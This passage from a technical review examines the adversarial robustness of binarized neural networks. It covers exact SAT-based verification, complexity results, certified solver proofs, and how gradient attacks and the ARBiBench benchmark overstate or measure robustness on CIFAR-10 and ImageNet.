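| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 2.1 | 0.009 s |

The strongest penalty sped up verification but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 35%. The penalty also works less well with ternary sparsification. Without adversarial training, it reduced the average threshold of the larger ternary MNIST network to 4.3, close to the masked network's 3.8, but the highest threshold was 146, compared with 22 in the masked network. Verification took an average of 886 seconds per image for the ternary network and 0.66 seconds for the masked one, which suggests that a few neurons with high thresholds can slow down the search.

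Unlike Khalil and colleagues' integer programs, the solver was fast enough to use during training. In the last ten epochs of training the larger networks, Jia and Rinard used the solver to search for adversarial examples wherever PGD had failed to find one, and trained the networks on the ones it found.

### The largest networks and budgets

EEV's larger network has four convolutional layers, with 32 to 64 channels each, and three fully connected layers. Its layer sizes imply about 48,000 hidden units for an MNIST image and 62,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. Jia and Rinard verified it on both full test sets, at perturbation budgets of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. There were no timeouts when the verification budget matched the one used in training. This appears to be the largest binarized network with exact robustness results, compared with 1,100 hidden neurons in Kim and Luedtke's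 largest.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, EEV took 0.18 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent building the formula. A 2019 verifier by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues for real-valued networks took 422 seconds on the same architecture. Across all the comparisons, EEV was between 338 and 2,441 times faster. Jia and Rinard took the older verifier's times from its paper, so hardware differences may account for a small part of the gap.

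A larger perturbation budget ε gives the solver more possibilities to search. For the small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1, average solving time rose from 0.0004 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 0.07 seconds at ε = 0.3, and one image in 10,000 timed out. Training at ε = 0.3 kept the average at 0.0006 seconds.

### Why no method is fast on every network

EEV is fast because its networks suit the solver, and a method that is fast on all networks is unlikely to exist. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any ±1 input makes a binarized network produce a given output. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always answer this in time polynomial in the network's size.

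The proof turns any SAT formula into a network. With true as +1 and false as -1, a weight of -1 negates a variable. A clause with three literals becomes the neuron

$$\operatorname{Sign}(l_1+l_2+l_3+2),$$

which outputs -1 only when all three literals are -1. To require all $m$ clauses at once, the last neuron computes $\operatorname{Sign}(C_1+\dots+C_m-(m-1))$, where $C_j$ is the output for clause $j$. It outputs +1 only if every clause does. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore also be a fast solver for all SAT problems.

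Goyal and Dutta then considered occlusion, in which the attacker covers a rectangle of the image. The problem is still NP-complete if each covered pixel can take its own value, but it becomes easy if the whole rectangle must have one grey value $c$.

With the rectangle's position fixed, the sum in first-layer neuron $k$ is $m_kc+q_k$, where $c$ is the rectangle's grey value and $m_k$ and $q_k$ are constants. As $c$ increases, the sum changes sign at most once, at $c=-q_k/m_k$. Later layers receive only these signs, so their outputs can't change at any other value of $c$. In Goyal and Dutta's example, the two first-layer sums are $2c+2$ and $2c+3$, which change sign at -1 and -1.5. Three test values, one from each interval, cover every possible grey. In general, checking a network with $N$ first-layer neurons takes at most $N+1$ runs for each position of the rectangle.

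The result matters most when $c$ can be any real number. An 8-bit image has only 256 grey levels, and trying them all takes fewer runs than the algorithm might need for a first layer of 500 neurons.

### Counting adversarial inputs

A single adversarial example is enough to make a network "not robust" at an image, however rare such examples are. For an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, there are 5,051 ways to flip at most two of them. The yes-or-no answer is the same whether five of these fool the network or 2,500 do, but random noise will rarely cause an error in the first case and will cause one about half the time in the second.

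In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues counted the inputs that violate a property instead of only checking whether one exists. They applied the method to robustness, fairness and Trojan attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in the network.

Listing every solution would take too long, so approximate counters repeatedly cut the set of solutions roughly in half. Each cut adds a random XOR constraint, which requires either an odd or an even number of some randomly chosen variables to be true. If $n$ solutions remain after $m$ cuts, the estimate is $n\cdot2^m$, so 30 solutions left after ten cuts give an estimate of 30,720. With the usual settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

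Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a counter that handles binarized neurons directly, as MiniSatCS does, and tested it on 960 robustness problems from Baluta and colleagues. Only 125 had no adversarial input. For the other 835, a yes-or-no check would have returned "not robust" without measuring how common the failures were.

### Checking the solver's work

When a solver finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running the network on it. A result that no attack exists is harder to trust, since a bug could make the solver skip part of the search. Yang and colleagues therefore had their solver write out a proof and built a separate program to check it. They verified the checker mathematically, down to its machine code.

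One of their examples contains the same three-input neuron, with other constraints that require $y$ to be false and $x_1\lor\lnot x_2$ to be true. Since $y$ is false, the neuron's constraint implies $\lnot x_1\lor\lnot x_3$ and $x_2\lor\lnot x_3$. If $x_3$ were true, $x_1$ would have to be false and $x_2$ true, which contradicts $x_1\lor\lnot x_2$, so $x_3$ must be false. The solver writes down only these two of the neuron's six clauses, because this part of the proof doesn't need the others. Leaving out unneeded clauses makes the proofs much shorter for neurons with hundreds of inputs.

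The new solver solved all 125 problems that had no adversarial input, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. CaDiCaL, a leading solver that works with ordinary clauses, solved 77. RoundingSat solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 of those proofs within the time limit. The new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS, which can't produce proofs.

Yang and colleagues' counter produced certified results for 827 of the 960 problems, compared with 41 for the earlier certified counter. On the problems both completed, it was 218 times faster. The earlier counter produced estimates for 663 problems, but its certificates had to list the value of every auxiliary variable and became too large to check in time.

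Certification also exposed a bug in the solver. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the neuron's literals but did not update the records it used for counting them, so it sometimes made incorrect inferences. The bug would have been hard to find through ordinary testing. The proofs show only that a formula has no solution, so they do not rule out errors in translating the network into the formula.

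### Bounds from polynomial optimization

SAT encodings need pixels with a fixed set of levels. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) gives up completeness to allow continuous pixels. Its method can prove that an image is safe, but an image may still be safe if the proof fails.

They wrote $a=\operatorname{Sign}(b)$ as two polynomial conditions, $a^2=1$ and $ab\ge0$, and looked for the smallest lead that the correct class could have over a chosen wrong one. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they relaxed it to a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices that software can solve efficiently. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the lead, and a positive bound proves robustness. The simplest relaxation could be worse than the linear one that integer-programming solvers use, but adding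 constraints that were redundant in the original problem fixed this.

They tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 500 units on 100 images. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level out of 255, the linear relaxation proved one image safe, and the semidefinite relaxation proved 21 safe in an average of 11 seconds. An integer-programming solver with a ten-minute limit proved 50 safe but took an average of 252 seconds. The semidefinite relaxation did better than the solver against $L_2$ attacks, proving 13 images safe at the largest attack size tested, while the solver proved six.

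The rounding problem returns when pixels are continuous. If a neuron's sum is computed as $-1.95\times10^{-14}$, the true value could be positive, in which case the sign function outputs -1 instead of +1. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues gave the integer-programming solver a margin of $10^{-7}$ around zero to reduce this risk. For their own method, they proposed interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error.

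### Ising machines

Two studies from early 2026 replaced the SAT solver with Ising machines, devices that search for low-energy states of many interacting two-valued variables. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, turned each condition of the attack into an energy penalty that is zero only when the condition holds. For the three-input neuron, the penalty is

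$$\big(x_1+(1-x_2)+x_3-2y-a\big)^2,$$

where $a$ is an extra 0-or-1 variable. The number of true literals is between 0 and 3, which takes two binary digits to write. The penalty is zero when $y$ is the first digit and $a$ the second, and the first digit is 1 exactly when at least two literals are true.

The largest network in the study had only seven hidden neurons and 66% accuracy on MNIST, but its verification problem had 2,235 variables and more than a million constraints. The attacker could flip up to 128 pixels. One heuristic solver, running on an ordinary computer, found an attack that satisfied every constraint.

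Singh and colleagues also tried special hardware on a smaller two-class network. A digital annealer from Fujitsu found an attack in 0.37 seconds, while the integer-programming solver Gurobi took 61 seconds. The best result from a D-Wave quantum annealer satisfied only 356 of the 1,273 constraints.

In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) used such imperfect results. They applied the pixel changes from each result to the image and ran the network on it. The altered image was often a working adversarial example even when some constraints failed. For the largest network, this happened in 438 of 2,000 runs for one digit and 1,510 for the other. Based on an earlier prototype, they projected that their chip design would run 178 times faster than an ordinary processor and use about 1,500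 times less power.

Like other heuristic searches, these machines can find attacks but can't prove that an image is safe. The test networks were also very weak. Vadlamani and colleagues report 56% accuracy for a full-size network that only had to distinguish 0 from 1. They allowed the attacker to flip up to 256 pixels.

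## How far gradient attacks overstate robustness, measured against exact verification

Subtracting a network's verifiable accuracy from its accuracy under PGD gives the share of test images that have an adversarial example PGD failed to find, if the verifier finished on every image. Jia and Rinard reported both figures for the networks they verified with EEV. With the usual surrogate gradient, about half of the images that one network classified correctly under PGD had adversarial examples that PGD missed. A better surrogate reduced that share to about a fifth.

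### The networks and the attack

The figures are for EEV's small and larger convolutional networks. Their activations are binary, but their weights can be -1, 0 or +1, so the networks are strictly speaking ternary, although Jia and Rinard call them binarized. Between 85% and 98% of the weights are zero.

Both networks round their inputs, in steps of 0.064 on CIFAR-10. At the largest budget there, 8/255, an attacker can move each pixel value within a range 0.063 wide. That is less than one step, so each value can reach at most two rounded levels, and the attacker has at most 3,072 yes-or-no choices per image. At 2/255, if the values were evenly spread, only about a quarter would be close enough to a rounding boundary to change level.

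Jia and Rinard used adversarial training for 200 epochs, gradually raising the perturbation budget over the first 100 and the number of PGD steps from 0 to 10 over the first 50. They then attacked the test images with 100 steps of PGD. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

### Changing the surrogate gradient

For the larger network on CIFAR-10, Jia and Rinard compared three surrogates at 8/255. They trained a separate network with each surrogate and used that surrogate in the PGD attack on the network. A fourth network used the adaptive surrogate and also trained on adversarial examples from the verifier.

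| Surrogate gradient | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 11.66 |
| Tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 10.28 |
| Adaptive | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 4.61 |
| Adaptive, with verifier-made examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 |

PGD missed an adversarial example for about half of the 22.79% of images on which the hard tanh network seemed to resist attack. The network's verifiable accuracy was 11.13%, barely above the 10% of a classifier that gives every image the same label and so cannot be attacked. Verifiable accuracy doubles from the first row to the last, although the four networks look about equally robust under PGD.

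The surrogates differ in how they treat neurons far from their thresholds. Hard tanh blocks the gradient completely once the pre-activation $r$ is beyond ±1. The adaptive surrogate uses

$$g_r=\big(1-\tanh^2(\alpha r)\big)\,g_q,$$

where $g_q$ is the gradient arriving at the neuron's output and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the slope falls away from the threshold. Ordinary tanh has $\alpha=1$. The table gives the share of the gradient that each surrogate passes.

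| Pre-activation | Hard tanh | Tanh, α = 1 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

A derivative as small as 0.0002 can be enough for PGD to succeed, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. In the three-neuron network from the discussion of integer programming, the pre-activations were 5, 5 and 20, and hard tanh gave a gradient of zero. Tanh's derivative is 0.0002 at the first two neurons and almost zero at the third, so the first two determine the gradient's sign on the 80 inputs where they have the same weight. One full-size step lowers both of their pre-activations from 5 to -3, and the attack succeeds.

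In a larger network, a slope that small is usually negligible next to the others. With ordinary tanh, the slope for a neuron at 0.5 is about 4,000 times the slope for a neuron at 5, but with $\alpha=0.2$ the ratio is only 2.4. A small $\alpha$ helps if the budget is large enough to flip the distant neuron. Otherwise, the attack wastes effort on neurons it can't flip. The best $\alpha$ therefore depends on the budget and on the size of the pre-activations, which changes during training.

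Jia and Rinard deal with this by choosing $\alpha$ again at the start of every epoch, a method they call adaptive gradient cancelling. They run PGD on 40 batches of 128 training images, try seven values from 0.6 to 3.0, and keep the value with which PGD fools the network most often. All neurons share the same $\alpha$, and the search didn't include values as low as 0.2, so a wider search or a separate value for each layer might find more adversarial examples.

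Each row in the comparison of surrogates changes both the attack and the network, so some of the reduction in the gap may come from the different network rather than a better attack. In the one test that changed only the attack, replacing hard tanh with tanh in PGD on a small network raised the attack's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%.

Adversarial training may also make the problem worse, because it favours any weights that make PGD fail, whether or not they make the network robust. If PGD uses hard tanh as its surrogate, training can make it fail by pushing pre-activations beyond ±1, where the surrogate's gradient is zero. This would explain why the hard tanh network scored almost as well as the others under PGD, but Jia and Rinard didn't report its pre-activations.

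### Networks that PGD can't tell apart

Even with the adaptive surrogate, the gap can be very large when the attacker's budget exceeds the one used in training, as the table shows for two copies of the larger MNIST network.

| Test budget | Trained at 0.1: PGD | Trained at 0.1: verifiable | Trained at 0.3: PGD | Trained at 0.3: verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 93.7% |
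| 0.2 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| 0.3 | 87.0% | 40.1% | 87.9% | 77.6% |

At a test budget of 0.3, the two networks' PGD accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but their verifiable accuracies differ by 37 points. At 0.1, the network with the higher PGD accuracy has the lower verifiable accuracy. Jia and Rinard noticed this reversal and concluded that PGD accuracy doesn't always rise with verifiable accuracy. The small MNIST network and the larger CIFAR-10 network show the same reversal at their smallest budgets.

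PGD accuracy also barely changed when robustness improved. Adding verifier-generated examples to the training of the larger MNIST network raised its verifiable accuracy at 0.3 from 72.48% to 77.59%, while its PGD accuracy went from 87.82% to 87.90%.

### The gap in full-precision networks

PGD misses adversarial examples for full-precision networks too. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained and verified networks with the same two architectures but full-precision weights and ReLU activations. They also used adversarial training, and they penalized ReLUs for switching on or off within the perturbation budget, because each ReLU that can switch adds a case for the verifier to check.

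Their verifier had a limit of 120 seconds per image, and they counted every unfinished image as not proved robust. The timeouts may make the gap look larger than it is. The table gives a range for the full-precision networks. The lower figure assumes that all the unfinished images were robust, and the higher figure assumes that none were.

| Small networks | Binary, gap in points | Full-precision, gap in points |
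|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 14.3 | 10.4–11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 7.6 | 2.1–4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5.7 | 4.0–6.5 |

On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 10% of images on a network with usable gradients. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) also found that PGD missed adversarial examples on full-precision networks, and for a larger share of images as the budget grew. A gap between PGD accuracy and verifiable accuracy therefore doesn't show a fault specific to binarization.

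But the gap is larger for the binary networks in three of the four cases, even though PGD ran for 100 steps on them and only 40 on the full-precision networks. At 8/255, the timeouts leave it unclear which gap is larger. The comparison of surrogates is better evidence of a problem specific to binary activations, because a ReLU network doesn't need a surrogate.

A saturated softmax may contribute to the remaining gap, in addition to the surrogate. Gupta and Ajanthan exposed this problem by rescaling the logits, which Jia and Rinard didn't try.

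### Verifiable accuracy of binary and full-precision networks

Jia and Rinard say their binary networks have "comparable verifiable accuracy in most cases" to full-precision networks. The table compares the two, again with a range where timeouts leave the full-precision figure uncertain.

| Budget | Binary, small | Full-precision, small | Binary, large | Full-precision, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
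| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.3% | 94.3–94.4% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.4% | 80.7–81.7% | 77.6% | 59.6–83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.1% | 45.9–47.8% | 30.5% | 41.4–51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.9% | 20.3–22.7% | 22.6% | 19.8–25.2% |

The small binary networks trail the full-precision ones at every budget, by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by one to four points at 8/255. Most of the 20-point gap exists before any attack, because the binary network's clean accuracy is 46.6%, compared with 61.1% for the full-precision network.

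In the published figures, the larger binary network leads the full-precision one at the largest perturbation budget on each dataset, by 18 points on MNIST and nearly three on CIFAR-10. Neither lead is secure, because the verifier finished on the binary networks but ran out of time on 24.1% of the images for the full-precision MNIST network and 5.4% for the CIFAR-10 one. If most of those images were robust, the full-precision networks would be ahead. Xiao and colleagues also checked only the first 1,000 test images for their larger networks, which adds an error of up to about three points either way.

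Other ways of training full-precision networks had produced better results by 2018. Xiao and colleagues list a network by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev with a proved accuracy of 35.2% on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The best binary network has 22.6%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Mirman and colleagues' result was 82.0%, compared with 77.6% for the best binary network.

All these networks are small and not very accurate. The larger binary CIFAR-10 network that Jia and Rinard trained at 8/255 labels only 35% of clean images correctly. Data augmentation usually improves accuracy, but they didn't use it. The penalty that speeds up verification also lowered clean accuracy, but without it the network's PGD accuracy was only 15.3%, and the solver hit its one-hour limit on 2 of 40 sampled images. No one knows how far gradient attacks overstate robustness in binarized networks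 as large as ResNet-18, because no exact verifier has handled one.

### Networks without adversarial training

The original claims were that binarization protects a network without special training. Jia and Rinard also verified some undefended networks, on 40 random test images each.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the small network either already misclassified each of the 40 images or had an adversarial example that the solver found. This held whether BinMask or the usual ternary threshold chose which weights to set to zero. With a sample of 40, the true share of robust images could still be as high as about 7%, compared with the networks' clean accuracy of 55%. The larger network, trained with the penalty that speeds up verification, also had a verifiable accuracy of zero.

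The MNIST results are more mixed. At a budget of 0.1, the small network was robust on 52% of the images with BinMask but on at most 15% with a ternary threshold. The larger network reached 70% with BinMask and the penalty, presumably at the same budget. All three networks have binary activations and clean accuracies of about 97%, so binarization can't explain the differences in robustness. Input rounding also protects black pixels at this budget.

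Jia and Rinard ran three other solvers on several of the same undefended networks and got the same verifiable accuracy each time, which provides some check on these figures. But they didn't report PGD accuracy for the undefended networks, so we can't calculate how much PGD would have overstated their robustness.

Much smaller changes can fool a network that doesn't round its inputs. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues tested undefended networks with ternary weights and binary activations. On their MNIST network, with each pixel allowed to change by one grey level, an integer-programming solver proved 50 of 100 images safe, found adversarial examples for 15 and left 35 undecided. Galloway and colleagues reported 78% accuracy for their undefended binary network under attack with pixel changes up to about 75 times as large.

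On CIFAR-10, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues tested a network with hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 units at a perturbation budget of 0.2/255. The network classified 22 of the first 40 test images correctly. The solver found adversarial examples for 12 of these, and the solver and the team's own semidefinite method together proved four safe. The other six remained undecided after an hour. Saving an image with 256 levels per colour would erase changes this small, so they aren't a practical attack. But for more than half of the correctly classified images, a fortieth of the standard 8/255 budget was enough to cause an error.

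## A benchmark of seven binarization methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Exact verifiers can't yet handle a network as large as ResNet-18, so the evidence on binarized networks of that size comes from attacks. The broadest set of tests is ARBiBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2023. They trained ResNet-18 at full precision and with seven binarization methods, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran ten attacks on the networks.

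All seven methods binarize both weights and activations, and they differ mainly in their scaling factors and surrogate gradients. The oldest, labeled BNN in the benchmark, is the method of Courbariaux and colleagues. ReActNet and ReCU are among the newest. ReActNet learns the threshold at which an activation changes sign, and ReCU pulls in extreme latent weights before taking their signs. The others are XNOR-Net, DoReFa, Bi-Real Net and XNOR-Net++.

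### What dividing by clean accuracy can hide

The networks aren't equally accurate on unaltered images, so Zhao and colleagues divide each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

On CIFAR-10, dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy changes little, because clean accuracy is 94% for the full-precision network and 90% to 92% for the binarized ones. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is 69% at full precision and only 54% to 60% for the binarized networks, so the division can change which network ranks higher. Averaged over two attacks that use only the predicted label, the divided score is 64% for the full-precision network and 73% to 78% for the binarized ones. Multiplying by clean accuracy recovers the accuracy under attack, which is 44.6% for the full-precision network and 40.7% to 45.4% for the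 binarized ones, five of which score lower than the full-precision network.

Because of the division, the scores also compare networks on different images. A less accurate network tends to get only the easier images right, and these are probably further from a decision boundary. Suppose one network classifies 70 of 100 images correctly, and 35 of those under attack, while another classifies 50 correctly, and 30 of those under attack. The second scores 60% and the first 50%, although the second makes more mistakes both with and without the attack. Testing only the images that every network classifies correctly would avoid this.

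### Opposite results on the two datasets

The table gives the scores under white-box attack, with the range over the seven binarized networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binarized | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57% | 15–44% | 14% | 22–48% |
| PGD | 7.9% | 0–4.6% | 2.5% | 5.7–26% |
| DeepFool | 37% | 1.4–15% | 22% | 44–60% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 25% | 1.0–16% | 6.2% | 17–50% |
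| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 34% | 6.6–25% | 27% | 40–68% |
| Mean | 32% | 6–21% | 14% | 27–51% |

Every binarized network does worse than the full-precision one on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet. Under PGD on ImageNet, the BNN network classifies about 14% of all images correctly and the full-precision network less than 2%, so dividing by clean accuracy doesn't cause this reversal.

The advantage on ImageNet, though, was measured with very small perturbations. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.003, but the caption of its results table gives 0.03. The smaller figure must be right, because Zhao and colleagues also write that the binarized networks' accuracy fell to zero at 0.03. A change of 0.003 is less than one grey level out of 255. The $L_2$ budget was 0.5 on both datasets, but a 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image,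 so the same budget allows only a seventh of the change per pixel.

### How strong the white-box attacks were

PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03 should reduce an undefended full-precision network's score on CIFAR-10 to about zero, as it did in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests at almost the same budget. In ARBiBench, such a network still scored 7.9%, and an appendix lists 12.8% for what should be the same test. None of the benchmark's ten attacks rescales the logits or adapts to the surrogate gradient.

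The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't show that binarized networks are weaker than full-precision ones, since a better attack would probably reduce the accuracy of them all to zero. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy differed little at the same budget, with 18% at full precision and 17% to 28% for the binarized networks. The CIFAR-10 results are still valid as upper limits on robustness. Ordinary PGD reduced all seven binarized networks to below 5% accuracy, and ReActNet and ReCU to zero, so these modern designs have little of the false robustness that earlier binarized networks showed.

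The binarized networks' advantage on ImageNet is harder to dismiss. They did much better than the full-precision network against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which normally work on logits, so a saturated softmax shouldn't stop them. The full-precision network's accuracy also fell to zero sooner under two attacks that don't use gradients.

However, every white-box attack on the binarized networks had to use a surrogate. The BNN method, which scored highest under all five attacks, originally used hard tanh as its surrogate. In one of Jia and Rinard's networks, PGD with hard tanh missed adversarial examples for about half of the images that appeared robust. BNN also has no scaling factor, and an MNIST network without one lost its apparent robustness when Galloway and colleagues added it. ReCU's formula has no scaling factor either, yet ReCU scored only 9% under PGD, so the missing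 factor can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the ImageNet test at 0.003 with rescaled logits and several surrogates would show how much of the advantage is real.

The clearest sign of masking comes from the benchmark's adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 0.03, a BNN network trained against PGD scored 68% under PGD but only 22% under Square Attack, barely above the undefended BNN network's 17%. The corresponding full-precision network scored 53% under PGD and 55% under Square Attack. Adversarial training seems to have taught the binarized network mainly to defeat PGD. The table of these results contains at least one error, because its full-precision row for another attack exactly repeats the BNN row for Square Attack. But the BNN figures for Square Attack match both the main results and Zhao and colleagues' description of them.

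### Attacks that only query the network

Five of the black-box attacks send altered images to the network and observe its output. SPSA, NAttack and Square Attack use the class scores. NAttack learns a normal distribution around the image whose samples are likely to fool the network. The Boundary and Evolutionary attacks use only the predicted label and search for the smallest change to the image that alters it. Square Attack was limited to 5,000 queries per image and the other four to 10,000. The perturbation limit was 0.03 on both datasets.

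| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binarized | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 58% | 51–58% | 32% | 48–58% |
| NAttack | 7.1% | 1.3–16% | 0.3% | 1.5–5.4% |
| Square Attack | 18% | 17–28% | 0.1% | 1.5–10% |
| Boundary | 64% | 68–75% | 79% | 67–72% |
| Evolutionary | 38% | 79–82% | 49% | 79–84% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that binarized networks are more robust under black-box attack. This holds on average, but most of the advantage comes from the Evolutionary attack, where the binarized networks lead by 30 to 44 points. Under the Boundary attack, they lead on CIFAR-10 and trail on ImageNet. NAttack and Square Attack break nearly every network on ImageNet.

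The scores of around 80% under the Evolutionary attack overstate the networks' robustness. The attacks on ImageNet used the same 1,000 images and the same budget, and Square Attack reduced every binarized network's score to about 10% or less. For at least 71% of the images that each binarized network had classified correctly, Square Attack found an adversarial example and the Evolutionary attack didn't. The Evolutionary attack scores may still matter in practice when an attacker can see only labels and has a limited number of queries.

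Even then, another attack may do better. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) ran two label-only attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, on a small binarized network. For the one image tested, the smallest $L_2$ change was 2.72 with Boundary and 0.82 with HopSkipJump. The ratio was similar for an ordinary network, at 1.33 and 0.44. *Exploring the Back Alleys* (2019) reports that Boundary worked very well on all networks without randomness except one, which was binarized. The attack worked poorly on random networks, whose changing answers give the search unreliable feedback.

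### Transfer between binarized and full-precision networks

The tenth attack, SI-NI-FGSM, was a transfer attack. It is an iterative form of FGSM that uses momentum and rescaled copies of the image so that its examples also fool other networks. Zhao and colleagues computed examples on each of the eight networks and tested them on the other seven.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on one binarized network transferred well to the others and severely reduced the full-precision network's accuracy. Examples made on the full-precision network did much less damage to the binarized ones. On ImageNet, examples transferred well among binarized networks but poorly between binarized and full-precision ones. An attacker targeting a binarized classifier should therefore train a binarized substitute, and a test that uses only a full-precision substitute will overstate the classifier's robustness.

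Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on a fully binarized network barely affected a full-precision one. Their result may differ from ARBiBench's because their binarized network resisted gradient attacks, so attacking it would have produced weak examples. PGD works well on ARBiBench's networks. The strongest examples there came from ReActNet and ReCU, the two networks that PGD broke completely on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation. But the benchmark has only one full-precision network, so it doesn't measure how well examples transfer between two full-precision networks.

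### Images per class, capacity and regions of interest

To explain the reversal between the datasets, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-10, which has ten classes and as many images as CIFAR-10. They made each class, such as "bird" or "snake", by merging five ImageNet categories. They then trained BNN and full-precision networks on variants of ImageNet-10 and attacked the networks with PGD.

With 6,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, the full-precision network was more robust than the BNN network. As the number was cut toward 1,200, close to ImageNet's, the BNN network became the more robust of the two. Changing the image resolution had no such effect, and the full-precision network was more robust at 224, 128 and 32 pixels a side.

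They couldn't test the effect of the number of classes directly, because ImageNet doesn't have enough images to make many classes of 6,000 images each. Instead they made the networks narrower, reasoning that a small network has too little capacity for ten classes, just as a large one has too little for a thousand. At a quarter of the original width the two networks were about equally robust, and at an eighth the BNN network was more robust.

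These experiments show that the reversal can occur with fewer than a thousand classes. It remains unclear whether the BNN network became harder to fool or only harder for PGD to attack, because the experiments used only one attack, PGD, and one binarization method, BNN. Less data and narrower layers could also change how confident the networks are, which would change the gradient. Running Square Attack on the same networks would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

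The benchmark's proposed explanation for the black-box results is that binarized networks base their decisions on smaller regions of the image, which an attacker with few queries is less likely to find. The evidence comes from class activation maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of an image contributes to the predicted class. On ImageNet, the maps of all seven binarized networks were more concentrated than the full-precision network's.

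This explanation doesn't fit the results well. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can change every pixel at once and doesn't have to find the important ones. Small regions should also protect against all the query attacks, but NAttack broke the binarized networks almost completely on ImageNet. The maps also differed less on CIFAR-10, where the advantage under the Evolutionary attack was larger.

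### Binarized and pruned networks

Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) proposed the idea about small regions in *BreakingBED* and supported it with the maps for a single picture of a car. They compared full-precision, binarized, pruned and distilled networks (distilled networks learn from another network's outputs). They binarized networks with XNOR-Net and with ABC-Net, which approximates each full-precision layer with a combination of several binary ones. They concluded that pruning made networks less robust to PGD and that binarization could make them more robust.

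On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 2, apparently in grey levels, reduced the accuracy of the full-precision and pruned versions of ResNet-20 to 10% within five steps. The binarized versions took 20 to 60 steps to fall that far, and a binarized ResNet-56 stayed above 10% for all 100 steps shown. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no distance limit, quickly broke every network.

A network that slows an attack is not necessarily robust, and the ImageNet results show that the number of attack steps can determine the outcome of a comparison. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 under PGD with a budget of 0.1.

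| Network | Clean | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 69.0% | 17.9% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| XNOR-Net | 49.1% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| ABC-Net, three binary bases | 59.8% | 23.9% | 20.8% | 17.8% | 15.1% |

XNOR-Net was less accurate than the full-precision network after two attack steps but more accurate after five. All three accuracies were still falling when the attack stopped. Vemparala and colleagues suggest that the straight-through estimator makes white-box attacks on binarized networks more difficult, which is a reason to run more steps or try another surrogate gradient.

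Under FGSM with a budget of 2, the full-precision ResNet-18 kept 12.8% accuracy and the binarized ones kept 7.6% to 11.3%. Zhao and colleagues divide these figures by clean accuracy, which gives 18.6% for the full-precision network and 15.4% to 18.9% for the binarized ones, so most of the full-precision network's lead disappears. The FGSM and PGD budgets are probably on different scales, since PGD at 0.1 lowered the full-precision network's accuracy more than FGSM at 2 did.

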